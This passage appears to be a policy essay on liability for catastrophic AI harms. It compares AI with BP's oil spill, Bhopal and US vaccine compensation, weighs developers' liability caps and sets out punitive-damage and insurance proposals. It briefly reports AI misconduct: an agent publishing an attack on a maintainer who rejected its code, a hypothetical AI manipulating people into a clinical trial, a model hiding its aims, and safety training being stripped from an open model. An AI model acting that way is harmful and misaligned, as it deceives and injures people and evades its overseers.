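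BP said in May that it would not rely on the cap, and it formally waived the cap in court that October. In June, after meeting with President Obama, it agreed to put $20 billion into a claims fund. An independent administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, ran the claims process. By early 2012 he had paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses. Those who took a quick final payment of $5,000 for an individual or $25,000 for a business had to give up their right to sue.

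BP's total bill eventually exceeded $65 billion before tax. The waiver accounts for much less of this than a comparison with the $75 million cap would suggest, because the cap never applied to several of the largest items:

- BP had to pay all of the clean-up costs, which came to more than $14 billion.
- The Clean Water Act imposes separate penalties for each barrel spilled. A judge found in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, which exposed it to as much as $13.7 billion, and it settled for $5.5 billion.
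- BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes, and agreed to pay $4 billion in that case.

The cap might have limited the rest, including payments to businesses and $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources. But it would not have applied if the spill had resulted from gross negligence or from a breach of federal safety rules by BP or its contractors. BP would very probably have lost its protection anyway, given what the judge later found. It was also under intense political pressure, and its business depended on government leases in the Gulf.

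BP mainly gave up, voluntarily, the chance to delay payment. If it had defended the liability cap, a hotel owner might have waited until 2014 for a ruling on gross negligence, and longer for any appeal, so BP's decision helped people who needed money in 2010. But after agreeing to an uncapped settlement with private claimants in 2012, BP tried and failed to stop payments to businesses that had not shown that the spill caused their losses.

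The cap probably did little to make BP careless, since any serious violation would remove it and BP had other large costs to fear. But the prospect of those costs did not prevent the disaster. Afterwards, the government broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling and strengthened the safety rules, but Congress did not abolish the cap. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management had raised it to about $168 million by 2023, mainly to account for inflation.

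A smaller oil company might still rely on the liability cap, or might waive it and then go bankrupt. BP's victims were fortunate that the company had earned more than $16 billion in profit the year before and could sell assets to pay them.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal leaked toxic gas over the city. Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, flew to India and said the company accepted moral responsibility. It never accepted legal liability, and it later blamed sabotage by a worker, an explanation that the Indian government and survivors' groups rejected.

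India passed a law making its government the sole representative of the victims, and then sued in New York, partly because it doubted that Indian courts could handle so large a case. Union Carbide argued that the case belonged in India, where the plant, the witnesses and most of the documents were, and where damages were likely to be much lower. In 1986 a federal judge agreed and dismissed the case, on the condition that the company submit to the Indian courts.

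In this case the parent company, Union Carbide, had enough money. When the Indian government feared that Union Carbide was selling off businesses, the company promised an Indian court that it would keep at least $3 billion in assets available. But it fought an order to make interim payments, and survivors had received nothing from it through the courts when India's Supreme Court announced a settlement in February 1989. The government had sought about $3 billion. Union Carbide and its subsidiary paid $470 million in the settlement, which ended all civil claims.

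The court based the settlement on about 105,000 victims, including 3,000 deaths. Indian tribunals eventually awarded compensation for almost 574,000 people, of whom 5,295 had died. Most of the additional victims had minor injuries, but $470 million divided among everyone compensated comes to about $820 each before interest. Survivors' groups put the death toll far higher than the official figure. Some of the money reached victims only after 2004, twenty years after the leak, and the government was more to blame for that delay than the company. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to reopen the settlement and make the company pay more.

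Anderson accepted moral responsibility, but this gave the victims nothing they could enforce, whether or not he meant it. A sympathetic reading is that he did, and that the company's lawyers then did what any large company's lawyers would do.

The Bhopal disaster led to stricter laws in several countries. In the United States, chemical plants had to tell local communities what hazardous substances they held. The industry also expanded a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared its American members with other chemical companies and found no evidence that members were reducing their pollution faster, and they may have been slower. The study measured toxic emissions rather than the risk of another disaster, but its findings are a reason to doubt that a voluntary accord will change much without penalties for companies that ignore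 it.

### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, American parents filed many lawsuits alleging that a whooping cough vaccine had caused brain damage. The science behind many of the claims was disputed, but the cost of insurance and litigation drove manufacturers out of the market. By the end of 1984, only one American company still sold the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Congress worried that children would go without vaccines, and in 1986 it created a no-fault compensation programme, which began accepting claims in 1988.

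A family must file a claim against the government before it can sue the manufacturer. A specialised court decides the claim without asking whether anyone was careless. The government publishes a table of injuries for each vaccine, and if a listed injury appears within the stated time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. For other injuries, the family must prove that the vaccine was the cause. The programme usually pays the family's lawyer even if a reasonable claim fails.

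The money comes from a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease it protects against, so buyers, including the government, pay for injuries through the price of vaccines. The programme had paid more than $5 billion by 2025, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs it. Slightly under half of the decided claims had succeeded. The programme pays medical costs without an overall limit, but its $250,000 maximum for a death has never increased. At that maximum, the 200 deaths in the grid example would cost $50 million, compared with $2 billion at $10 million each.

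A family that rejects the court's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but with little chance of success. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine was defectively designed. Families can still claim that a batch was badly made or that the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate, though the law presumes that warnings were adequate if they met federal requirements. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that this left nobody responsible for making manufacturers adopt safer designs. The majority thought that regulators and the compensation programme provided enough oversight.

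The evidence from vaccine manufacturers, whose liability was limited by a 1986 US law, is mixed. The law also required doctors to report certain injuries, and these reports helped reveal a bowel problem linked to a rotavirus vaccine, which its maker withdrew in 1999. Manufacturers also replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that had fewer side effects, but researchers had begun work on the replacement before the law passed, when the threat of lawsuits was strongest. Nobody can say whether manufacturers would have made other improvements if they had remained liable.

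### When did the victims get paid?

The companies' statements of responsibility are a poor guide to what the victims received. Union Carbide accepted moral responsibility, but its victims received very little. Thousands of families have received substantial sums for vaccine injuries, although the vaccine makers accepted almost no moral responsibility.

Victims did better when money was already available. Nuclear insurers and the vaccine fund could pay without waiting for a company to sell assets, and BP was rich enough to create a fund within weeks. Victims also did better when they did not have to prove negligence and when it was clear whom to claim from. After the Bhopal disaster, the parties argued for more than four years over where the case should be heard, who was at fault and how much to pay before any money was paid.

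Even when claimants don't have to prove fault, they may go uncompensated if causation is hard to prove. The United States has a separate no-fault programme for injuries from covid vaccines and treatments, which requires stronger medical evidence and does not cover lawyers' fees. By mid-2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims.

Political power also mattered. The American government could threaten BP's future in the Gulf of Mexico, but India had much less influence over Union Carbide, which did most of its business elsewhere. If a frontier model caused a disaster in a country where its developer had no staff or assets, the victims could be in a position closer to that of Bhopal's victims.

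### Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Some writers, including Trout, want to copy parts of the nuclear system for AI, but AI differs from nuclear power and vaccines in ways that would make this difficult.

Reactor owners control their reactors and inspectors can visit every site, but AI developers have less control over how people use their models. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI, and any of them could try to misuse it. People can also run open models on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do. Vaccines have millions of users too, but a bad reaction mainly harms the person who received the dose, while a criminal with an AI model could harm millions of people who had never used one. Channelling liability to one company would also be harder with AI. Victims of a nuclear accident know whose reactor failed, but victims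 of an attack on the grid might not know which model the criminal used, or he might have used several.

Insurers and governments also know far less about how often AI disasters will happen and how large they will be than they know about vaccine injuries or nuclear accidents. Vaccine officials have decades of records showing that the programme compensates about one person for every million doses, which makes it possible to set a tax that covers the claims. Nuclear engineers have had few severe accidents to study, but they can model how pumps, valves and cooling systems fail. Even so, estimates of the nuclear subsidy differ by a factor of 55. The 1% chance of a grid attack in the earlier calculations is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. Criminals adapt to safeguards, and developers replace their models every few months, so last year's data may be of little use.

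Companies sharing the cost of one AI disaster through a fund could also face claims over disasters of their own. The nuclear system spreads the cost of one accident over 95 reactors, most of which would probably be unaffected. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a new technique for bypassing safeguards might work on several of their models at once.

The most important difference is that nuclear plants and vaccines need a licence, whereas no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse permission to build a reactor or order one to shut down, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve a vaccine before anyone sells it. These agencies can demand precautions that a company with limited liability has too little financial reason to take.

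Licensing does not guarantee safety. The federal agency that approved BP's plans for its well also collected royalties from the oil companies it was supposed to police. An AI regulator could make up for weaker liability only if it had enough expertise to recognise a dangerous model and enough independence to stop its release.

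## Is it inconsistent to accept responsibility and seek limited liability?

At a September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley criticized AI companies for warning that their products might escape control and then refusing to take responsibility for the damage, MeriTalk reports. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* compares AI companies to parents who regret what their teenage children do but disclaim responsibility for it. Temple Law School's *AI Welfare and the Law* repeats a complaint from the journalist Karen Hao and others that the industry calls its systems autonomous "agents" while lobbying against rules that would make developers liable.

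Spelled out, the charge of inconsistency has three premises:

1. Accepting responsibility for a harm includes accepting a duty to repair it.
2. Seeking limited liability means refusing to let anyone enforce that duty.
3. Whoever refuses enforcement of a duty has not fully accepted it.

If all three are true, a developer cannot fully accept responsibility for extreme harms while lobbying for a liability cap. The charge of inconsistency applies only to companies that do both, so it fits OpenAI, which supported the Illinois liability shield, better than Anthropic, which opposed it.

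### Does accepting responsibility include a duty to repair?

A surgeon is responsible for her patient, but if he dies in an operation she performed well, she owes his family an explanation and probably no compensation. Developers can say that they accepted responsibility in the same sense, by undertaking to build and test their models carefully but not to pay for whatever happened next.

But a surgeon who carelessly leaves a swab inside her patient owes more than an explanation. Someone who accepts a duty to take care also accepts the consequences of failing in it, or the acceptance means very little. The first premise is therefore true of a careless developer, but applying it to a careful one requires a separate argument.

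Even a careless developer might object to how much it has to pay. In 1995 the philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined two drivers who glance at a shop window. One hits a motorcyclist and owes $5 million, while the other, who was just as careless, owes nothing. Waldron doubted that this was fair. His argument has some force when a junior engineer's single slip leads to a trillion dollars of losses, but much less when executives spent months deciding to release a model they had publicly called dangerous.

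### Is seeking a limit the same as refusing enforcement?

Almost every company has limited liability in the sense that its shareholders do not have to pay its debts, and this is not seen as bad faith. A developer might also want a cap because it fears mistaken jury verdicts or years of lawsuits in fifty states, or it might want a different kind of enforcement. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Officials would decide claims and award scheduled benefits, and people could no longer bring state tort claims for the harms the scheme covered. A developer that supported this scheme would still expect to have to pay for those harms.

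These objections show that the second premise is too broad, but they don't justify an ordinary cap. A cap only has an effect when a developer owes more than the maximum, and it then cancels the excess, whatever the company's reasons for wanting it. If the company is worried about mistaken verdicts, a better appeals process would address that without cancelling debts that juries got right. The bakery has no reason to expect that it will ever do more harm than it can pay for, whereas a frontier developer that warns of catastrophes does. The developer is also asking for a limit on top of the one that every company already has.

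### Can someone accept a duty and oppose its enforcement?

People accept many duties that they would not want a court to enforce. A man who promises to visit his mother every Sunday may mean it and still think it absurd that she could sue him for staying home.

His mother, though, can see whether he turns up and tell him what she thinks of him. The widow whose husband's ventilator failed has no similar way to hold the developer to account. The developer is more like a borrower who says he will certainly repay a loan but asks the lender to sign a promise never to sue. The lender would be right to wonder how firmly he had accepted the debt.

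The third premise is also stronger for companies than for people. The executives who accepted responsibility may have left by the time a disaster happens, and their successors would have to justify spending shareholders' money on a debt that no court recognised. If the company went bankrupt, its landlord and cloud suppliers would have claims on what was left, but the families could not claim anything on the basis of a purely moral debt.

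The inconsistency argument therefore works against only some limits on liability. A developer can consistently accept responsibility and still prefer scheduled benefits to jury trials, or want a limit on what it owes when it was careful. But it takes back part of the responsibility it accepted if it seeks a limit that would protect it even when it was careless and would leave victims with no other source of money. The limit in SB 3444, the Illinois bill, had both of these features.

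### Could developers owe the care and society share the cost?

A defender of limited liability could argue that a developer must take full care and account fully for its conduct, but that society, which shares the benefits of AI, should share the cost of repairing any harm.

Suppose a model would earn its developer $3 billion, give its users $20 billion more in value than they paid for it, and cause $10 billion of expected harm. Releasing it would make society $13 billion better off on average. But if the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $7 billion on average, so it wouldn't release the model.

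The obvious reply is that the developer could charge more. Users who stand to gain $20 billion would presumably pay another $7 billion if they had to. If society covers the harm instead, it subsidizes the developer and its customers, who then have less reason to consider whether a safer model would meet their needs.

The defender therefore has to rely on benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as a cheaper medicine that reaches people who never buy AI. These could be large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create. But such benefits are a reason to give the developer a grant or tax credit, which would reward it for the good it does without weakening its incentive to prevent disasters.

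Victims who never agreed to the risk are a harder problem for the defender. Chakravorti, who helped assemble a register of 103 AI risks, writes that the people who bore the costs did so mostly without consent or return. The man on the ventilator had no say in whether the developer released its model. The defender can answer that people routinely impose risks on each other, as drivers do, and that this is fair enough if everyone benefits and the injured are looked after. New Zealand has roughly this arrangement. A public scheme pays for accidental injuries whoever was at fault, and in exchange people mostly cannot sue for compensation. A New Zealand driver can consistently feel fully responsible for a crash and support that rule.

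If the law caps a developer's liability and no public fund covers the rest, the victims bear the remaining losses. Suppose the cap were $1 billion and American victims of the grid attack had $52 billion in valid claims. If everyone got the same fraction, each bereaved family would collect about $190,000 of its $10 million claim. Taxpayers could cover the missing $51 billion for roughly $390 per American household, but unless they do, society has not shared the cost. Anyone who defends a cap on the grounds that society shares the benefits should therefore also want a fund that pays the rest.

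### What does a promise show if it costs nothing?

A developer's public statements may not show whether it would compensate victims willingly. Suppose that half of all developers would and the other half would do so only if forced. Both groups can say "we accept responsibility" without giving anything up, so there is still a 50% chance that a developer who says it is reluctant.

Opposing a liability shield is more expensive. On the earlier figures, complete immunity would be worth $520 million to the developer in the grid example, so a reluctant company would usually want it. If 80% of willing developers and 20% of reluctant ones opposed the shield, an observer could be 80% confident that a company opposing it was willing.

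Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is therefore some evidence that the company is sincere, though weaker evidence than those invented numbers suggest. The bill might have failed even without Anthropic's opposition. A company that markets itself on safety may also win customers by opposing a liability shield, and one that expects courts to reject most victims' claims gives up little by letting victims sue.

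A developer has the same duties to a victim's widow whether or not it was sincere about its safety policy. And a sincere executive might still support a cap on liability because she feared that a single verdict would destroy the company and its safety research.

### Can reputation, share value and staff replace legal cost?

Even if the law makes a developer pay little for carelessness, other people might make it lose money. Customers, for example, could leave, as The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026) recommends when a company won't stand by what its AI agents say.

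Customers punish companies that mislead the people they deal with. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in 2008 that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that when companies broke environmental laws, their share value fell by about the same amount as the legal penalties, so reputational damage seemed to add very little. This is probably because pollution mostly hurts people who don't buy from the polluter. The grid victims are in the same position. An attack that killed 200 people would get far more attention than a typical pollution case, so reputation might matter more, but it would be risky to rely on it.

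Share value is not a fully independent check either. Investors sell after a disaster partly because they expect the company to pay damages, and a cap would give them less reason to sell.

Employees have sometimes changed what their company does. In 2018 thousands of Google staff objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it and publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Staff pressure can be quick and well informed, but it depends on who works there and how easily they could find another job. It is also more likely to stop a project than to get victims paid, since many employees own shares that would lose value if the company paid compensation it did not legally owe.

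### Does a careful developer still owe something?

Suppose the developer tested its model thoroughly, used the best safeguards anyone knew of, and had good reasons to release it. The model still contributed to the deaths of the 200 people.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel much worse than a passenger beside him. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and thought it would be insane never to feel it. Friends will tell the driver that it was not his fault, and they will be right, but we would have doubts about a driver who agreed with them too quickly. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, asks whether the feeling makes sense if the driver was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed.

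Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, compares two drivers who both neglected to get their brakes checked. One kills a child, has nightmares, and feels that he must do something for the family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning, books a brake check and drives off without difficulty. Wolf thinks that an impartial observer should blame them equally. Yet she would be appalled if the driver who killed the child behaved like the other one. Her explanation is that there is a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for more than an impartial observer would assign to you.

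This is easier to accept if we separate judging whether someone is to blame from judging their character, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* does. A chief executive who did nothing wrong would deserve no blame for the attack, but we would think less of him if he went straight back to promoting the next model.

A virtue is not yet a debt, though. David Enoch comes closer to one. He thinks that taking responsibility works somewhat like making a promise, in that it creates a responsibility that was not there before, and that people sometimes have a duty to do it. A developer that has said for years that it takes responsibility for the effects of its models may have used this power already. It could hardly tell the families afterwards that it had meant only the effects that were its fault. (Enoch also worries that public schemes like New Zealand's leave people too little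 room to take responsibility for the accidents they cause.)

Tony Honoré's *Responsibility and Luck* (1988) compares acting to placing a bet. People take the credit and the profit when their actions turn out well, even by luck, so it is fair that they also bear some responsibility when things turn out badly. On this argument, a developer bears some responsibility for bad outcomes regardless of what it has said. Honoré called this outcome responsibility, but he thought legal liability required something more, such as fault or an especially dangerous activity.

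Honoré's argument fits a frontier developer better than it fits a lorry driver. The driver earns a wage, whereas the developer released a product to millions of people, knowing that some of them were criminals, and would have kept the profits if nothing had gone wrong. But the bets Honoré describes are fair only because most people win more often than they lose, and a single extreme harm could wipe out everything a developer has gained. His argument therefore supports making the developer pay some compensation, but not clearly the full amount.

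A reasonable minimum is that the developer should not profit from the release. In the earlier example, it made $3 billion from the model, enough to give each of the 200 families $10 million and leave $1 billion for people with damaged homes. The developer would also owe the families a full account of what it knew, which only it can give. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the present secrecy about safety practices leaves everyone worse off. That would include the families, who could not tell whether the developer had been careful or had only claimed to be.

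### How much belongs to developers and how much to users?

When many people contribute to a disaster, each can blame the others. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, written by a bioethicist, describes a small example. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a programming library, rejected some code from an AI agent, and the agent then published an attack on him. The person who ran the agent contacted him anonymously and said it had acted on its own. The article calls this sort of excuse "responsibility laundering".

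Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, answers the excuse by tracing what a model does back to five layers of human choices:

- someone decides what the system should optimise for;
- the developer selects the training data and shapes how the model behaves;
- a company, often a different one, chooses the audience, the instructions and the safeguards;
- a user writes the prompt;
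- operators and users watch for harm afterwards and correct it, or fail to.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chose the die, but not how any particular roll would land. For each party, he asks whether the choice was really theirs, whether it caused a kind of harm they could have foreseen, and what share of the responsibility they should have. The more specifically someone intended the result, the more responsible they are.

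Hilbert overstates how much the first layer explains. Most language models start by learning to predict the next word, and choosing that goal tells us almost nothing about an attack on a power grid. What connects the developer to the attack is that it knew people might misuse the model in this way and released it anyway. (Hilbert has also given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he is not a detached observer.)

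In the grid example, the criminal had by far the most specific intention, so on Hilbert's account he deserves the most blame. That is surely right, but his blame for murder doesn't reduce the developer's blame for carelessness, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

The cost of repair is fixed, so someone has to divide it. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the responsibility for the 200 deaths to the criminal, 20% to the electricity company, and 10% each to the software maker and the developer. The criminal has no money. If the others pay only their own shares, the developer owes $200 million and the families go without $1.2 billion. If the others also cover the criminal's share in proportion to their own, the developer owes $500 million and the families are paid in full. The developer can fairly complain that it is paying for a murderer, but the families would have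 a stronger complaint if the cost fell on them, because they did nothing to bring about the attack. Hilbert would reach a similar result where nobody can separate the contributions, because he would then let victims collect the full amount from any responsible party.

Blame can also fall on users who are not criminals and had little control. Porter and colleagues warn that keeping a human in charge of an autonomous system can leave the nearest operator blamed for faults he could neither see nor fix. For example, an engineer at the electricity company might approve an agent's changes at three in the morning, a minute before the power fails. The developer had months to test the model, while the engineer had only a screen of code and a button to approve it. Most of the blame he would receive belongs to the developer and to whoever designed his job. A user who spent weeks defeating the safeguards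 should bear much more responsibility than the engineer, but the developer is still partly responsible if those safeguards were weaker than they should have been.

### Four test cases

Suppose a developer lobbies for a $1 billion cap and promises to pay valid claims above it. Unlike BP, which waived an existing cap, this developer is asking for a new one. If its promise is only a public statement, the developer can withdraw it. And if the developer becomes insolvent, a bankruptcy court may reverse payments that it had no legal obligation to make. The promise would then be worthless in the largest disasters, when victims would need it most, so this developer is inconsistent. It could fix most of the problem by making the promise legally binding, such as through a contract that an independent trustee could enforce for future victims. Even then, the cap would protect rivals that had promised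 nothing, and the developer would bear some responsibility for what happened to their victims.

A developer might oppose caps but disclaim liability in its contracts, much as Anthropic does. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability* reports that AI vendors typically disclaim liability for errors and that businesses take on the risk by deploying the product. The developer is not being inconsistent in its treatment of the widow, because she signed nothing and can still sue. The same is true of its treatment of a large electricity company whose lawyers could have negotiated better terms or rejected the contract.

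A developer has a weaker case for limiting its liability to ordinary consumers, who can only click "agree". *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* recounts that manufacturers of physical products used similar disclaimers until courts threw them out. Such disclaimers survive for software. The Prindle Institute (2026) gives the example of a friend who tells you something false and then says he did warn you he could be wrong. He still owes you an apology. A developer that accepts responsibility for its model and then limits a badly injured customer to $120 in damages is behaving like that friend, and on that point it is inconsistent.

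The third developer released its model openly, and someone else modified it before the attack. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers to sort AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals. Under that law, an owner was responsible for his dog, but nobody was responsible for a fox. An open model that thousands of people have copied and changed is like a fox if it is fairly harmless. But the developer chose to release this model, whereas foxes were wild to begin with.

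How much responsibility that developer bears depends on what the modification did. If the criminal trained the model on stolen manuals for control systems, and it could not have planned the attack otherwise, he added the danger himself and the developer's share is small. If he only removed the safeguards, the developer's share stays large, because developers know how easily people can do this. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could move responsibility from an open model's developer to the people who deploy and use it. That may be fair to a business that reads the warning and goes ahead, but it doesn't help the widow, because in her case only the criminal could have read the warning. A developer that accepts responsibility for its models cannot consistently deny responsibility for this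 one just because it gave away the means of controlling it.

The last developer caused a harm that no one could have foreseen. Developers will claim this more often than it is true. Philosophy News points out that people already know a good deal about the gaps in their understanding of AI, for instance that systems perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, so companies have a duty to watch for the resulting problems. Hilbert likewise asks only whether the developer could have foreseen the kind of harm, so a developer that had expected criminals to attack a bank would not be excused because they attacked a power grid instead.

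If a model read a bedtime story aloud and one of the sounds switched off a common make of ventilator because of a previously unknown fault, nobody should blame the developer. The developer could support a limit on its liability for accidents like this without contradicting any responsibility it had accepted. It should still tell the victims' families and the ventilator's manufacturer everything it knows, change the model's voice that day, and give up what it earned from the product. If it learned about the fault and kept using the voice for another week, any deaths this caused would be its fault.

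## Which liability and insurance designs could close the gap?

A reform can collect money from developers before a disaster, after a smaller accident, or after the disaster itself. The timing matters because a developer that could easily pay beforehand may be bankrupt afterwards.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that developers be strictly liable for the harm their models do and, after smaller accidents, also pay punitive damages for the disasters they risked. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would owe punitive damages as well as compensation, because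 a model that deceives people might have done something far worse.

Suppose that a year before the grid attack, another criminal used the same model to black out one small town, and the residents had valid claims for $100 million. Suppose also that when the developer released the model, there was a 1% chance of an accident like this and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. (Earlier examples put the chance of the grid attack at 1%, but Weil's proposal depends on small accidents being much more common than disasters.) If nobody could collect damages after the disaster, the release carried this much expected harm that the developer would never pay for:

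0.01% × $1 trillion = $100 million

A court could charge for this harm only when a small accident happened, which is one time in a hundred. Each accident would therefore have to bear a hundred times as much:

$100 million ÷ 1% = $10 billion

The developer would then pay $100 million on average, equal to the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster would save the developer an average of $50 million.

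The $10 billion would go to the people in the town, so the widow in the grid example would get none of it. Strict liability would make her own claim easier, and the threat of punitive damages is meant to prevent deaths like her husband's.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

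N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total expected harm that people could collect damages for. For the whole town, CP is $100 million and CT is 1% of that, or $1 million. If the last term equals 1, S is $10 billion.

The last term measures how closely the accident is related to the disaster. If precautions that halved the risk of small blackouts would also halve the risk of the disaster, EP is 1. If they would cut the risk of the disaster by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the accidents for which people could collect damages. An accident that shares its causes with the disaster therefore leads to higher punitive damages than one with little connection to it, such as a chatbot's libel.

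A statute would have to define CT carefully. Weil suggests courts could estimate it from the harm a system has actually done. In this example, that would make CT $100 million instead of $1 million, and the town's punitive damages would fall to $100 million. The developer would pay them only one time in a hundred, so its expected punitive damages would be $1 million for $100 million of risk.

It is also unclear what N should include. In the grid attack, a court that counted only valid claims would exclude lost business and arrive at $52 billion. A developer with $130 billion could pay that, so N would be zero. The proposal works better for the pandemic that killed 100,000 people, because the valid claims alone come to $1 trillion. To make it work for the grid attack, legislators would have to count lost business in N or let the businesses sue.

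### Would courts allow it, and could developers pay?

Under existing law, a court would almost certainly refuse to award the $10 billion. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil said in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that courts were unlikely to drop this requirement. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, whether or not it acted maliciously. Courts have not adopted their view. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that courts could not easily make an exception for AI alone, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route.

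A state legislature could remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages. Calandrillo (2012), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, criticises the Supreme Court for drawing an arbitrary line at about ten times the actual damages. In 2003, the Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensatory damages. The town's award would be a hundred times the residents' losses. Capping it at ten times would reduce it to $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay $10 million for $100 million of risk.

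According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, some precedents support punitive damages at high multiples of actual damages. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in 2007 it held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm in the 1993 case was to the plaintiff. Almost everyone who would die in the larger disaster would be outside the town's lawsuit. Weil thinks a statute might address part of the Court's concern, because it would warn developers in advance.

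Even if the courts allowed the award, the developer would need enough money to pay it. The table shows how the award depends on the number of small accidents per disaster. The extinction column values 8 billion lives at $10 million each and leaves out future generations.

| Small accidents per disaster | Punitive damages per accident for a $1 trillion disaster | Punitive damages per accident for human extinction |
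|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | $8,000 trillion |
| 100 | $10 billion | $800 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $80 trillion |

A developer with $130 billion could pay any award in the middle column, though the largest would nearly ruin it. It could not pay any of the extinction awards. Only the smallest award in the middle column would be at most ten times the town's losses. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if small accidents are rare, and a model that hid its aims until it could achieve them might cause no small accidents. The proposal can work without the accidents happening, though, as long as developers expect to pay for them.

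Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that jury awards would give developers only a vague signal about what to fix, so they might see hiring good lawyers as a safer investment than preventing harm. McMichael (2013) cites empirical evidence that punitive damages do little to make defendants more careful. Weil replies that juries can hear competing experts, and that juries' estimates can be rough as long as they are not biased in one direction.

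But a limit on awards biases them downward. Suppose half of juries would award $1 billion and half $19 billion, for an average of $10 billion. If the developer could pay no more than $10 billion, the average payment would fall to $5.5 billion.

### Making one company liable, up to a limit

Trout proposes liability rules modelled on those for nuclear power for a narrow class of events, "Critical AI Occurrences", that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, and it would have to carry insurance. Its liability would be strict and capped. A statute could define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of failure, the weapon or the target, such as critical infrastructure.

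In the grid example, the widow would have only one company to sue. The developer could not shift the blame onto the electricity company or the software maker, and probably not onto the criminal. If the cap were $200 billion, the $52 billion of valid claims would fall below it, and every family could collect in full if the insurance and the developer's assets were enough to pay them.

The factory owner would still get nothing unless the statute also let businesses claim for lost trade. If it did, there would be $200 billion to cover $1 trillion of claims, and each bereaved family would get $2 million of its $10 million claim. Legislators who wanted to compensate the factory owner would therefore need to require that claims for deaths and injuries be paid first.

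Weil objects that a cap like the nuclear one makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate people rather than prevent catastrophes, and that engineers know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make very capable models safe. Trout answers that insolvency already limits what a developer pays, so a cap set well above its assets, with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability does now. He is right in principle, but the cap would have to rise as the industry grows, since Anthropic alone may already hold more than $200 billion.

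Another drawback of making only the developer liable is that tort law would give neither the control software's maker nor the electricity company a reason to pay for a $1 million repair that would have stopped the attack. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially as models act more independently and users understand them less. This is more convincing when an agent attacks the grid without instructions than when a criminal exploits a flaw that someone else could have fixed. A statute could let the developer recover money from a company that ignored a known flaw, but this would bring back some of the lawsuits that Trout wants to avoid.

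### When do insurers reduce risk?

Compulsory insurance achieves little unless the developer is liable, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A liability policy pays only what the policyholder owes, so the factory owner, who has no claim, would get nothing even if the developer held a trillion-dollar policy.

If the developer is liable, requiring it to buy insurance brings in an insurer, which has less reason to be optimistic about the risk. Trout suspects that the most successful developers are the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay now for an uncertain future loss.

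Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a developer pays $100 million a year for $10 billion of cover against a 1% risk, and a $20 million safeguard would halve the risk. If the insurer halves the premium for installing the safeguard, the developer saves $50 million on the premium and installs it. If the insurer cannot tell whether the safeguard works and charges the same premium either way, the developer has no financial reason to install it. The insurer might profit in both cases, but it reduces the risk only if it charges less when the safeguard is installed.

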